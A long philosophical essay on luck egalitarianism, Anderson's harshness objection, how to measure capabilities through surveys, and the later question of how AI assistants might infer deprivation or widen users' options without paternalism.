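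Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, accuses luck egalitarians of abandoning such people. She describes an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and hits another car. Paramedics hear that he was at fault and leave him to die at the roadside. Luck egalitarians can reply that paramedics shouldn't judge fault in a hurry. But on the strictest version of the theory, if he is on a respirator when a court finds him at fault, he has no claim to further treatment. If he survived but lost his sight, a post office could justly turn away his guide dog, even if it had to admit the guide dogs of people born blind.

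Some people end up worse off through their own choices without having wasted their options. A mother who is short of money may drop her insurance to buy food, and a man who gives up his job to care for a sick parent may become poor. Anderson thinks such choices can be reasonable or even obligatory. A rule that denied help to everyone who could have avoided a loss would deny it to many people who behaved well.

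Fault may still matter when there isn't enough help for everyone. *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* (Albertsen and Nielsen 2020) describes a case that luck egalitarians often use in reply, in which doctors can save either a reckless driver or an innocent pedestrian. Many people would save the pedestrian. That is a reason to treat her first, but not to leave the driver untreated when the doctors have time for both.

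### A gamble that one person loses

Suppose everyone in a town can either take 8 units of income for certain or take a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Maya and Leo both gamble, and Maya gets 10 while Leo gets nothing. They had the same options and made the same choice, so someone who looks only at what was open to them beforehand will find nothing unfair. Leo wasn't especially foolish, since the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, more than the 8 he turned down.

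Suppose 100 people gamble and 10 of them lose, while another 100, including Ruth, take the 8. The table shows what each person would end up with under five policies, assuming a person needs at least 4 to live decently.

| Policy | Ruth, who was cautious | Maya, who won | Leo, who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| A floor of 4, paid for by everyone except the losers | 7.79 | 9.79 | 4 |
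| A floor of 4, paid for by the gamblers | 8 | 9.56 | 4 |
| Gamblers share all their winnings | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Losers get another 8, paid for by everyone else | 7.58 | 9.58 | 8 |

*Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Fleurbaey 2007) argues that we should never hold people responsible for their good or bad luck. Leo may like gambling, but he probably doesn't like losing, so we can't say that he got the life he wanted.

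This principle doesn't settle what Leo should receive. Fleurbaey considers two ways of applying it. We can ask what each person would have had if she had been as cautious as the most cautious people in town. Everyone would have had 8, so nobody, including Leo, needs compensation. Or we can ask what each person would have had with average luck, given her own attitude to risk. The gamblers would have had 9 each, so they should share their winnings. Knight (2021), in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, also wants to remove the influence of luck in gambles that people could have declined.

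When gamblers share their winnings, Ruth pays nothing, and officials need to know only who gambled, not why. But sharing turns the gamble into a guaranteed 9. Ronald Dworkin objects that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers, so people who enjoy gambling would lose a way of life they prefer. This is a good objection to sharing lottery prizes but a weak one to sharing hospital bills, since Bert wanted the wind in his hair, not the chance of an operation he couldn't afford.

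Sharing also does little for people who take very bad risks. Albertsen and Nielsen imagine Bullet Bob, who plays Russian roulette with bullets so thin that they are more likely to injure than kill him. If a gamble paid 10 only one time in ten, sharing would leave each gambler with 1, far below the floor.

What we should do for Bert and Bob depends on why their fates seem too harsh. The philosopher Kristin Voigt (2007), in *The Harshness Objection*, concludes that critics have overstated the objection. According to Albertsen and Nielsen, she considers four possible grounds for it:

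- There are limits to the punishment that anyone can deserve.
- A risky choice can have results out of all proportion to the risk.
- Basic needs have a special status.
- People have a duty to relieve suffering.

These grounds support different policies. Bert deserves a fine at most for breaking the helmet law, but luck egalitarians can say that they aren't punishing him. If the problem is that he took a small risk and suffered an enormous loss, riders who take the same risk should share the cost. On that view, Bob would have little to complain about, because he should have expected a terrible injury. But if the problem is suffering or an unmet basic need, both men should get medical care, however reckless they were.

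### Anderson's lifelong guarantee

Anderson thinks citizens owe one another lifelong access to the functionings they need to live as equals. As human beings, they need food, shelter and medical care, and the freedom and knowledge to think for themselves. To take part in the economy, they need education, a choice of occupation and fair pay. As citizens, they need political rights and the use of streets, shops and buses without anyone treating them as outcasts.

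Nobody loses this access through bad luck or bad judgement. Even convicted criminals, who may lose some liberties, keep their claim to food, shelter and medical care. So Bert gets his operation. Leo gets access to enough to live as an equal, though not necessarily the 8 he turned down, and he may have to work for it if he is able and can find a job.

The guarantee covers particular kinds of goods, not a level of happiness. Suppose a careless driver injures her leg in a crash that kills her son. She may suffer far more from his death than from the injury, but Anderson thinks others owe her treatment for her leg and no compensation for her grief. Similarly, a smoker with lung cancer is entitled to treatment but not to compensation for his fear of dying. People therefore still have strong reasons to look after themselves.

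People may have less reason to be careful with money if cautious people pay for the guarantee. A worse gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, is worth 7 on average, so anyone who goes by averages will take the certain 8. A floor of 4 at other people's expense raises the gamble's value to him to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so he will gamble. The town then loses 1 on average each time someone gambles, and Ruth helps to pay for it. If the gamblers as a group pay for the floor, the gamble is still worth only 7 to them on average, and they have no reason to prefer it.

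Anderson's solution is to charge for some dangerous activities in advance. A tax on each packet of cigarettes could cover the cost of treating smokers, so non-smokers wouldn't have to pay. This would be harder in Bert's case, because nobody can collect a charge every time he rides without a helmet, and a higher annual tax on motorcycles would also fall on riders who wear one.

The economist John Roemer would reduce a sick smoker's medical subsidy according to how responsible he was for smoking. Anderson objects that people could then lose access to care when they most need it. Roemer's plan is also intrusive, because it would compare each smoker with people of the same sex, race, class and occupation, among other things. Suppose people in one group of smokers typically smoke for eight years and those in another for twenty-five. Roemer would hold an eight-year smoker from the first group and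 a twenty-five-year smoker from the second equally responsible, and give them equal help.

Officials would have to examine people's lives in even more detail to judge fault more closely. Anderson describes a man who began smoking as a soldier. To decide whether he deserves treatment, someone must judge how far he should have resisted pressure from his fellow soldiers and the stress of combat, and whether he should have stopped after the war. He also has an incentive to present himself as helpless. Nobody needs to make these judgments if he will get treatment regardless of fault.

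Anderson's own view still requires some inspection, because she lets access to an income depend on work. Officials have to find out whether a person is fit to work, is caring for anyone and has a job available. But these questions are about what the person can do now, and are usually easier to answer and less insulting than asking whether she deserved her misfortune.

Some luck egalitarians would protect imprudent people by making insurance compulsory for their own good. Anderson thinks a state that does this is telling citizens they are too stupid to run their lives. She defends the guarantee on the grounds that people must not abandon one another, whatever the person in need once agreed to. This duty can also justify making everyone contribute. If Bert's neighbours have to pay for his operation when he can't, they can fairly ask him to pay towards it in advance, even if they trust his judgement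 completely.

Albertsen and Nielsen think the most serious form of Anderson's objection is that luck egalitarianism is inconsistent. Luck egalitarians start from the belief that everyone matters equally, but refusing easily available help to someone in desperate need seems to contradict that belief. *The Harshness Objection is Not (too) Harsh for Luck Egalitarianism* (2022) replies that a luck egalitarian who understands equal treatment properly would not support disrespectful policies, such as healthcare that depends too heavily on personal responsibility. If so, luck egalitarians can agree with Anderson about Bert's operation, but only if they give up the claim that his fault alone justifies withholding it.

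### Fresh starts

In *Freedom with forgiveness*, Fleurbaey (2005) defends giving a fresh start to people who come to believe they mismanaged their resources earlier in life. Many people think it unfair to tax someone who has always been frugal to help a spendthrift who now regrets overspending. Fleurbaey replies that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom. A woman of forty may no longer want what she wanted at twenty, and without a fresh start her earlier choices may bind her for life.

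Fresh starts can be expensive for people who were careful. Suppose Ines and Paul each have 100 to last their whole lives. In the first half, Ines spends 50 and Paul spends 80, so she has 50 left and he has 20. If Paul regrets his spending and the government divides what is left equally, they get 35 each. Over their lives, Paul spends 115 and Ines 85. People who expect this have a reason to spend early, because part of what they save may go to someone else.

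People might also pretend to have regrets. Fleurbaey finds that forgiving policies still differ significantly from unforgiving ones when people can do this. The best policy in his analysis redistributes money and puts protective limits on early decisions. For example, if nobody could spend more than 60 in the first half of life, Paul would have at least 40 left. An equal division would then give each of them 45, and Ines would lose 5 instead of 15.

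Limits like these look paternalistic because they stop Paul from spending his own money as he likes, but they also protect Ines. If she has to help him when he runs out, she has a legitimate interest in how quickly he spends.

A fresh start suits Paul better than Leo. Leo regrets losing, but he may still think the gamble was worth taking and want to take it again. If only people who have changed their minds can get help, he has to claim that he has changed his, and officials would have to look into his plans and feelings to check. Offering help without asking about regret would avoid this, but a generous offer would remove the reason to be careful. If losers get another 8, Leo ends up with more than Ruth, who took no risk and helped to pay for him. A smaller second chance, such as a place on a training course, would cost her less and still give him a way to recover.

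### Arneson's revision

Arneson's theory of equal opportunity for welfare would have left Leo with no claim. Arneson withdrew the theory in a 1999 article, "Equal Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted". Albertsen and Nielsen describe his position in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) as combining responsibility with special concern for the worst off. Under this position, Leo's choice can weaken his claim without removing it.

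The square root used earlier to illustrate prioritarianism shows how this might work. Raising Leo from 0 to 4 increases the value of his life from 0 to 2. Taking the 4 units from Ruth would lower the value of hers from √8 to √4, a loss of about 0.83, so the transfer does more good than harm. If we count Leo's gain at half its value because he chose to take the risk, it is worth 1, and the transfer is still justified. It stops being justified if we count less than about 41 per cent of his gain.

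Taking the money from Maya is easier to justify. She would lose only about 0.71, because she already has more. She also took the same risk as Leo, so any discount for his choice should apply to her too. Leo's fault therefore weakens his claim against Ruth but gives Maya no reason to refuse him.

The right discount is hard to determine. If it depends on how much each person is to blame, officials have to ask the questions about character and upbringing that Anderson finds demeaning. Arneson can avoid some of this because he cares how people's lives go, and humiliating investigations make them worse. He could support a hospital that treats everyone without asking about fault, if it does more good than one that asks. But his support would depend on the hospital's effects, whereas Anderson thinks citizens owe each other treatment even if asking about fault would do more good.

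### What a capability view can accept

The capability approach allows us to assess people's options throughout their adult lives, not only at the start. Maya and Leo had the same capabilities before the gamble, but the day after it she has many lives to choose from and he can't even choose to eat. A capability theorist who looks again then will find that Leo lacks capabilities he needs. The theorist can therefore adopt Anderson's lifelong guarantee without becoming a functionings theorist. Anderson presents it as a guarantee of capabilities, limited to those that people need to live as equals.

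A capability theorist can also make the options less dangerous. The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska argues that luck egalitarians need a principle to specify which opportunities to cushion against disadvantage. For example, the town could announce in advance that gamblers will pay for a floor of 4. Everyone would then choose between a certain 8 and a gamble that pays about 9.56 or 4. Their options would still be equal, but none would lead to destitution. Sharing all the winnings would take this policy further, but nobody could then gamble for a bigger prize.

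Olsaretti points out that deciding someone is responsible for a choice doesn't settle what consequences she should bear. An employer who holds a worker responsible for being late could sack her, dock her pay or ask her to make up the time. Similarly, Bert's crash caused his injury, but other people decide whether the hospital will operate and who will pay. A principle of stakes is a rule for assigning such consequences, and Brouwer and Kloeg (2024), in *Luck egalitarianism*, treat the need for one as central to the theory.

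Fresh starts also fit a capability view, because they give people like Paul more options. They leave Ines with fewer, so a capability theorist has to weigh his freedom to change his mind against her freedom to use what she saved.

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum of achieved functionings is appropriate only if people can decline what they are offered. Bert arrives at the hospital unconscious, so the surgeons should operate to restore his ability to choose. If he were awake and competent, he could refuse. Anderson distinguishes Bert's right to refuse treatment from other people's duty to offer it. Even if Bert had signed a promise never to ask for help, the hospital would still have to offer to operate.

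A capability theorist can't adopt Arneson's reason for helping Leo, although she may often recommend the same help. Suppose the town offers Leo a room and a place on a training course, and he uses neither. Arneson would have a reason to try something else, because Leo's life is still going badly. A capability theorist would think the town had given Leo what it owed him, as long as the offers were real and stayed open. Before concluding this, she should find out whether the room is safe and whether Leo knows about it.

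## How to tell a chosen abstention from deprivation

If the town offers Leo a room and he never moves in, an official can see that the room is empty but not why. Leo may prefer his sister's sofa, or the lock may be broken. Anyone who judges how well off people are by their capabilities has this problem constantly, because most unused options, unlike most achievements, aren't visible. Refined functionings don't avoid the problem, because an evaluator still has to find out whether someone had food before recording her as (unfed, {fed, unfed}).

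Occasionally a person tells others that she is abstaining by choice. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning About Development*, uses the example of Gandhi's 1932 fast against untouchability and a British plan for separate electorates. Gandhi had announced what he was doing and why, so nobody could have mistaken him for a man without food. But most people who go without something don't announce why, and some who say they aren't hungry are hiding that they have no money.

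### Asking people what they could do

The most direct method is to ask people what they are able to do. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists developed for adults, has five questions, about stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For attachment, a person chooses between four statements, ranging from being able to have a lot of love, friendship and support to being able to have none. *Measuring What Matters* notes that ICECAP's designers chose the topics by interviewing the kinds of people who would answer the questions, whereas experts chose the topics for OxCap, a 64-question alternative. Asking assumes that people know what they could do and understand the question.

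Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, tested this by having 34 people think aloud while they filled in the form. Raters found an error or an obvious struggle in 16 of 170 answers (about 9 per cent), compared with 15 of 204 (about 7 per cent) on the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. One woman understood the idea, saying she could have plenty of love and friendship but was picky about company. But many participants answered about what they had rather than what they could have. The word "can" puzzled some of them, including a man who wondered whether the question about love meant whether he was worthy of it.

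Participants also disagreed about what counts as an obstacle. Some described family commitments as a choice, and others as a limit on their independence. Some thought about the present, and others about what they might achieve one day. Thinking about the future makes a person's options look wider. Al-Janabi and colleagues recommend telling people which period and constraints to consider.

People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. For *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (2014), Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues gave people ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, and left out those who said their health or well-being had changed. Agreement between the two sets of answers from the remaining 187 people ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 on the capability questions and from 0.60 to 0.79 on the health questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance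 and 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of the overall score was 0.72 for capability and 0.83 for health. That is good enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but a weak basis for deciding whether a particular person is deprived.

The method works least well for some of the people who most need others to understand them. Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia*, gave 23 people with dementia two questionnaires about capability and two about health. The error rates were 18.3 and 13.7 per cent on the capability questionnaires, and 8.4 and 5.1 per cent on the health ones. Earlier studies had found error rates of 3.9 to 5.7 per cent on capability questionnaires among people without dementia. Few of the mistakes came from forgetting, and about half came from not understanding the question.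 A single item, about being able to do things that make you feel valued, accounted for 13 of the 21 errors on one questionnaire. Plainer wording might therefore help a lot.

A high score can be hard to interpret even when people answer without difficulty. *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units* reports on patients in 12 Austrian hospitals. On every topic except physical and emotional suffering, between 67 and 85 per cent gave the best possible answer. They may have had excellent care or stopped expecting much. Their scores correlated at only 0.35 with EQ-5D, a health measure, so the questionnaire measures something besides health, but the correlation can't show that it measures capability.

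Researchers usually validate such questionnaires by checking that scores are higher where expected, for instance among healthier people. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* (Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn, 2019) reviewed 24 studies of the version for older people and found that it does well on this kind of test, though there are some problems with how well its questions cover what they should. However, a questionnaire that recorded only functionings could also pass this test, since healthier people usually do more as well as having more options.

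Asking people about both capability and functioning at once is more informative. In *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017), 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis rated both what they were able to do and what they actually did. The two ratings were equal in 86 per cent of the 4,637 pairs. Capability was higher in 12 per cent, and functioning was higher in 2 per cent, which should be impossible. Still, 34 per cent of those who answered every question reported a gap in at least one of the five areas. Gaps were most common for achievement (17 per cent) and least common for attachment (8 per cent).

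A gap between what people say they can achieve and what they say they do achieve may not reflect a choice. Al-Janabi didn't ask people for their reasons, but people in poor health were more likely to report gaps than people in full health, which makes choice a doubtful explanation. For example, a woman who achieves less because of chronic pain, not by choice, may still say she can achieve a lot because she remembers doing so or hopes to recover.

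### Asking why something is missing

A survey can instead ask people what they lack and why. The British sociologist Peter Townsend had included going without a cooked breakfast in his 1979 index of deprivation, and David Piachaud objected that some people don't want one. Mack and Lansley, in *Poor Britain*, therefore asked people which of 35 items they had, and whether they lacked the others by choice or because they couldn't afford them. Most of the public considered 26 of the items necessities. For these, the survey counted both everybody who lacked the item and the smaller number who couldn't afford it. Poverty researchers call lacking a necessity because you can't afford it an enforced lack.

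Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009), in *The Development of Capability Indicators*, used this device in a survey based on Nussbaum's list, with over 60 indicators and 1,048 respondents. They had to decide which reasons count as deprivation:

| What the person lacks | Reasons scored as deprivation | Reasons not scored as deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh meat, chicken or fish twice a week** | Cannot afford it | Vegetarian, doesn't like it, no time to prepare it |
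| **Freedom to move home** | Lack of money | Council unlikely to rehouse them, family responsibilities |
| **A week's holiday away each year** | Lack of money | No time, doesn't want one |

The first row correctly gives vegetarians the same score as people who eat steak. But it counts only money as an obstacle, so a tenant who can't move because the council won't rehouse her is scored as able to move, as is a woman who can't leave because of her children's schooling. Counting every other reason as an obstacle would also be wrong, because it would include a man who has no time to cook if he spends his evenings playing golf. To distinguish him from a mother with two jobs, the survey would have to ask what each of them would need to give up in order to cook, which is the central question in Wolff and de-Shalit's account of genuine opportunity.

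Some of the other questions are only about what has happened, such as whether the person has ever been assaulted. A better question is whether anything, such as religion or family pressure, prohibits her from using contraception, even if she has never needed it. This measures the option directly, whether or not she uses it.

Anand and colleagues then checked their indicators against people's satisfaction with their lives. After they dropped the weakest indicators, 17 remained related to satisfaction at the 5 per cent significance level. If 60 indicators were all unrelated to satisfaction, about three would still pass that test by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all 17. But satisfaction is an odd test for a capability measure. Sen turned to capabilities partly because deprived people can be satisfied, and the better an indicator identifies such people, the less closely it will track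 satisfaction.

### Working backwards from achievements

Some researchers try to infer people's options from their achievements alone, for example by comparing groups. Suppose 40 per cent of poor adults haven't seen a dentist for two years, compared with 20 per cent of well-off adults. If all the well-off adults who stayed away did so by choice, and poor adults are just as likely to make that choice, then half of the poor adults who stayed away faced some obstacle. Phillips reasons in a similar way about seats in parliament. The comparison estimates how many people face an obstacle but doesn't identify them, and it fails if the groups have different preferences, as Quakers and their neighbours do about joining the army.

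Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard, who helped design a framework for monitoring equality in Britain, compare groups by what people achieve, whether they have choice and control, and whether others treat them with dignity. One of Al-Janabi's findings suggests why the extra information may be needed. People with and without degrees reported very similar functionings, but those with degrees reported higher capabilities, a difference that comparing achievements alone would have missed. However, the difference may only reflect graduates being better at telling questions about capabilities from questions about functionings.

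The economist Jaya Krishnakumar uses a statistical model in which capability is a hidden variable that affects several achievements at once. In its simplest form,

yⱼ = λⱼq + eⱼ

where q is a person's capability, yⱼ is one of her achievements, λⱼ is how strongly capability affects that achievement, and eⱼ is everything else, including her tastes and luck. In the fuller model, q depends in turn on circumstances such as laws and public services.

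Nobody observes q, but the correlations between achievements can show how strongly each one reflects it. For example, schooling might have a correlation of 0.48 with health and 0.40 with housing, while health and housing have a correlation of 0.30. If capability is the only thing connecting the three, and every variable is scaled to have a variance of 1, each correlation is the product of the two achievements' λs. The λ for schooling is then √(0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.8, and the same method gives 0.6 for health and 0.5 for housing. Schooling has the highest λ, so it would be the best single guide of the three to people's capability.

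The model's weak point is its assumption that achievements are correlated only because they all depend on capability. A monk gives up property, marriage and a comfortable house for a single reason. Because he scores low on several achievements at once, the model will classify him as having had few options.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, simply counts the lack of any of ten basic items in health, education and living standards as a deprivation, whatever the reason. Like Sen's use of life expectancy, this relies on hardly anyone going without such things by choice. A household counts as poor only if its deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight, which partly guards against mistaking choice for poverty. Nutrition has a weight of one sixth, so the woman who fasts would not make her household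 count as poor unless it also lacked other things. The monk might still count as poor if he ate little and lived in a hut with a dirt floor, a wood fire and almost no possessions. An official therefore shouldn't use the index alone to decide what to do about any one household.

### Adaptive preferences

Asking people why they lack something works only if they know the reason. The philosopher Jon Elster compares some people to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, as a way to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. In Mack and Lansley's survey, such people would truthfully tick the box for not wanting an item, even though they stopped wanting it because they couldn't have it.

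Surveys contain answers that look like this. *Poverty, preference or pensioners?* (2013) discusses a critique by Stephen McKay, who claimed that older people are more likely than younger people to say they don't want the things they lack, despite having lower incomes. Kelly (2014), in *Subjective Well being and the Measurement of Poverty*, lists McKay among several critics who think adaptation can affect answers to the enforced-lack question. Crettaz and Suter (2013) describe the worry that disadvantaged people adapt by comparing themselves with others who are as badly off or worse, and lowering their expectations to match.

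Asking about functionings doesn't avoid this problem. In the think-aloud interviews, a 77-year-old man said he had to sit down for five minutes every half hour, but then reported no mobility problems because he was doing well for his age. Al-Janabi and colleagues found this lowering of standards more often on the health questionnaire than on the capability one. On the capability questions, older people tended to change what they meant by achievement, from careers to health, hobbies and family, and it would be strange to call that change a mistake.

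The idea of adaptive preferences is dangerous when used by someone who has already decided what people should want. He counts a deaf woman as deprived if she says her life is worse because she can't hear, but also if she says she is happy signing, because he thinks she has adapted. Nothing she could say would change his mind, so he has stopped treating her answer as evidence. Many contented people with few options would also choose the same life if they had more.

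Interviewers have better ways to check for adaptation than deciding that an answer sounds wrong. They can ask about facts, such as whether there is a bus and what the ticket costs, because those answers are less likely to change with a person's hopes. They can also compare people with similar tastes but different means. Suppose 30 per cent of well-off pensioners say they don't want a holiday, and 60 per cent of poor pensioners say the same. If poverty is the only relevant difference between the groups, around half of the poor pensioners who don't want a holiday might want one if they had more money. If the figure were 30 per cent in both groups, the simplest explanation would be that some pensioners like staying at home.

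The best check is to make the option available and see whether the person takes it. If they still decline after they have had time to get used to having it, the suspicion that their refusal was sour grapes was probably wrong. Even if the suspicion was right, it justified offering the option, not forcing them to take it.

### A thousand people who skip lunch

At a large firm, 1,000 employees regularly skip lunch. A hundred of them can't afford it, and the other 900 are dieting, fasting, working or not hungry. The manager notices that some people skip lunch mainly in the week before payday. This is true of 70 per cent of those who can't afford lunch and 10 per cent of the rest.

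| | Cannot afford lunch | Skip it by choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shows the warning sign** | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| **Doesn't show it** | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 160 people with the sign, or 44 per cent, are deprived. Although the sign is seven times as common among people who can't afford lunch, there are nine times as many people who can. If the manager made all 160 eat a meal in the canteen, he would override the choices of 90 people to feed 70, and would miss the other 30 people who can't afford lunch.

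He might reply that going hungry is much worse than having to eat an unwanted sandwich. The compulsory lunch is better than doing nothing if feeding a hungry person does more than 1.3 times as much good as forcing a meal on someone else does harm, and it may well do so. But he could instead offer all 160 people a free meal they can decline. If 60 of the 70 he meant to help accepted, he would miss ten of them but force lunch on nobody.

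Better still, he could offer the meal to all 1,000, since an offer does little harm to people who don't need it. If the same proportion accepted, he would reach about 86 of the 100 people who can't afford lunch, more than the compulsory scheme does. This would cost more, because some people who could afford lunch would accept too, and he couldn't tell from an acceptance whether someone had been deprived. But nobody would have to admit to being poor or be singled out for looking poor.

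An offer is not always enough, because a person may refuse out of embarrassment or doubt that the meal is really free. The manager should therefore make the offer easy to accept and leave it open. Asking people in private why they skip lunch would also help, and would reveal obstacles that a free meal doesn't remove, such as shifts that leave no time to eat.

The balance would change if poverty were more common. If 400 of the 1,000 couldn't afford lunch, 340 people would show the same sign, and 280 of them (82 per cent) would be deprived. The balance would also change for someone who couldn't answer a question or accept an offer. If a person has collapsed, it is reasonable to feed her first and ask later, even if the evidence is weak.

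### What an AI system might infer

An AI assistant may see many more signs than the manager. A user might mention skipping lunch, ask for the cheapest way to cook rice, and want help with a letter to her landlord. It is still unclear how reliably AI systems can tell from such conversations whether someone lacks an option or has declined it. Any test would need to compare the system's guesses with people's actual circumstances, and it should report more than overall accuracy. The manager's warning sign classifies 880 of the 1,000 employees correctly, or 88 per cent. Assuming that everyone skips lunch by choice would be right 90 per cent of the time but would miss every employee who lacks the option.

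More information can improve the guesses. Suppose the system looks for a second sign that is as strong as the first and unrelated to it, both among people who can't afford lunch and among those who can. If it flags only people who show both signs, it would flag 49 who can't afford lunch and 9 who can, so 84 per cent of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 51 of the 100 people who can't afford lunch, and it would have to search the messages or purchases of all 1,000 people to find the other 49. Real signs are seldom unrelated, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

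Most of the loss of privacy falls on people who were never deprived, and they gain nothing from it. Those the system correctly identifies as deprived end up with a record that they are poor, a fact they may have tried to hide. That record could harm them if it reached an employer or a lender. Adaptation also remains a problem, since someone who has persuaded herself that she doesn't like lunch will tell an assistant the same thing she would tell an interviewer.

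Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that researchers trying to make machine learning systems fair have mostly measured resources, and so carry over the biases against disabled people that capability theorists find in Rawls. He thinks we should ask, among other things, whether the public can understand and verify any replacement measure. A guess drawn from private conversations does poorly on this test, because outsiders can't check it without reading the conversations, and the person may never learn that anyone made it. If the assistant asks her, or mentions in passing that a place nearby serves free meals, she can correct or ignore a wrong guess, and nobody needs to keep a record of it.

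## AI systems designed to expand people's options

When an assistant mentions that a place nearby serves free meals, the user learns of an option and still decides whether to take it. To build assistants that generally behave this way, developers need a definition of expanding someone's options that is precise enough to check a design or train a system. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes a definition for checking designs. Machine-learning researchers have turned a much simpler measure into a training objective.

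### When a system benefits someone

London and Heidari start from Sen's capability set Q and add an explicit term for the society a person lives in. They then assess the lives in Q in two ways.

One assessment concerns basic capabilities, for which they use Nussbaum's list of ten. Let r(b) be a person's levels of the ten in life b, and let θ be the minimum levels that others owe her. Her "real freedom" is the set of available lives that reach every minimum:

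Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

The other assessment concerns her own plans. Sen's valuation function gives each life a single number, but London and Heidari's function v scores it separately on each of her goals, since many people don't think everything they value can be traded off on one scale. One life beats another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Her maximal lives are the ones in Q that no other life beats. The scores express her considered values, which may differ from what she wants at the moment.

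Suppose Nora is eighty and cares most about independence and family. Living alone would score 9 for independence and 4 for family, moving in with her daughter would score 4 and 9, and a care home would score 3 and 3. Living alone and living with her daughter are her maximal lives, because the care home scores lower than either on both values.

London and Heidari think any morally permissible interaction with Nora must meet two conditions:

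1. If she had at least one life that reached every minimum, she must still have one afterwards.
2. For each of her maximal lives, she must still have a life that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

Closing the care home would therefore not wrong Nora, although it would leave her with fewer options. But suppose her daughter installs a monitoring system that Nora can't switch off. The daughter worries less and visits more, so living alone now scores 7 for independence and 7 for family time. The total has risen from 13 to 14, but Nora can no longer choose a life that scores 9 for independence, so the monitor fails the second condition. London and Heidari keep the scores separate because nobody else may decide that more family time makes up for her lost independence.

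London and Heidari describe two ways a system can substantially help someone. It can improve a person's real freedom, especially by lifting her above a minimum she couldn't reach before, as when software helps rescuers find people under a collapsed building. Or it can advance her life plans, by leaving her a life as good as each of her maximal lives and offering one better than at least one of them. A program that helps an older man in early cognitive decline plan his meals and shopping might do this. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone adds an option, but London and Heidari call the benefit weak because for most people it does neither.

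London and Heidari's formula for advancing life plans is too strict if read literally. Suppose Nora can switch the monitor off. She can still have 9 and 4 on her two goals, but now she can also have 7 and 7. She may well prefer this compromise, but it doesn't count as help under the formula because it doesn't beat either of her old maximal lives on both goals. London and Heidari give a better rule when they explain the formula, which is that a new way of carrying out a life plan is enough.

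A more serious limit is that the model holds a person's values fixed and covers her options at only one moment. If a year with the monitor led Nora to care less about independence, her scores would no longer reflect the loss. London and Heidari intend the conditions as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, not as rules to program into a machine.

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) would focus such an assessment on conversion factors. An online tutor can bring a good course to a pupil in a remote village, but it does little for her if the connection keeps failing or her family thinks girls should leave school early. A developer who tests only the software will miss both obstacles.

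### When a system may interfere

London and Heidari show when paternalism is justified with a case adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A man who means to go uptown is so absorbed in talking with a friend on a subway platform that he boards a downtown train, and the friend pulls him off. For this to be justified, the friend must know what the man would choose if he were well informed, and the man must be ignorant of some fact that would change his choice. There must also be no way to tell him in time, and interfering must not leave him worse off than the mistake would.

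An assistant that can talk to its user will rarely meet the third requirement, since it can tell her that she is on the wrong train. London and Heidari's more plausible examples are systems that people set up to restrain themselves. Someone might install software that stops her sending emails when she is drunk, or an older man might ask a system to cut off calls that look like scams. In these cases the user has chosen the restriction in advance and can limit how far it goes and how long it lasts.

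Interference that fails any of the four requirements is unjustified paternalism. London and Heidari distinguish it from four other wrongs:

| Wrong | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Unjustified paternalism** | Someone restricts a person's options for her own good without good enough grounds | A son monitors his mother's home for her safety, although she values privacy more |
| **Coercion** | Someone threatens to make her worse off | Ransomware locks her files until she pays |
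| **Deception** | Someone controls what she knows so that she chooses what he prefers | A company hides how much a device records |
| **Exploitation** | Someone uses her for his own or another person's material gain | A social media company profits from keeping her online while her health suffers |
| **Domination** | Someone has enough power over her choices to get his way, whatever she values | Whoever controls a news feed steers its readers towards a political movement |

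Capability sets alone don't distinguish all of these wrongs. A son and an advertising company might install the same monitor and change Nora's options in exactly the same way, and only their aims would make one paternalistic and the other exploitative. An exploitative offer may add an option that she freely accepts. London and Heidari bring such offers under their first condition by counting fair treatment as part of the basic capability for affiliation. That makes the condition hard to apply, because someone has to decide what is fair before judging whether Nora is above the minimum.

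### Empowerment as a training objective

To train a system, researchers need a number they can calculate. Many use empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, or series of actions, and S′ is the later state. The mutual information I(A; S′) measures in bits how much knowing the action helps an observer predict that state, and "max" means the largest value across all ways of choosing actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so four reachable states give 2 bits and eight give 3. Unreliable actions carry less information. Two buttons with different results give 1 bit if they always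 work, but only about 0.53 bits if each produces the other's result one time in ten.

A robot can raise a person's empowerment without knowing what she wants, which makes the measure appealing for assistance. But it treats all states alike. If a robot unlocks four more rooms for someone who already has four, her empowerment rises by one bit, even if the new rooms are empty. The objections to judging freedom by counting options apply here too.

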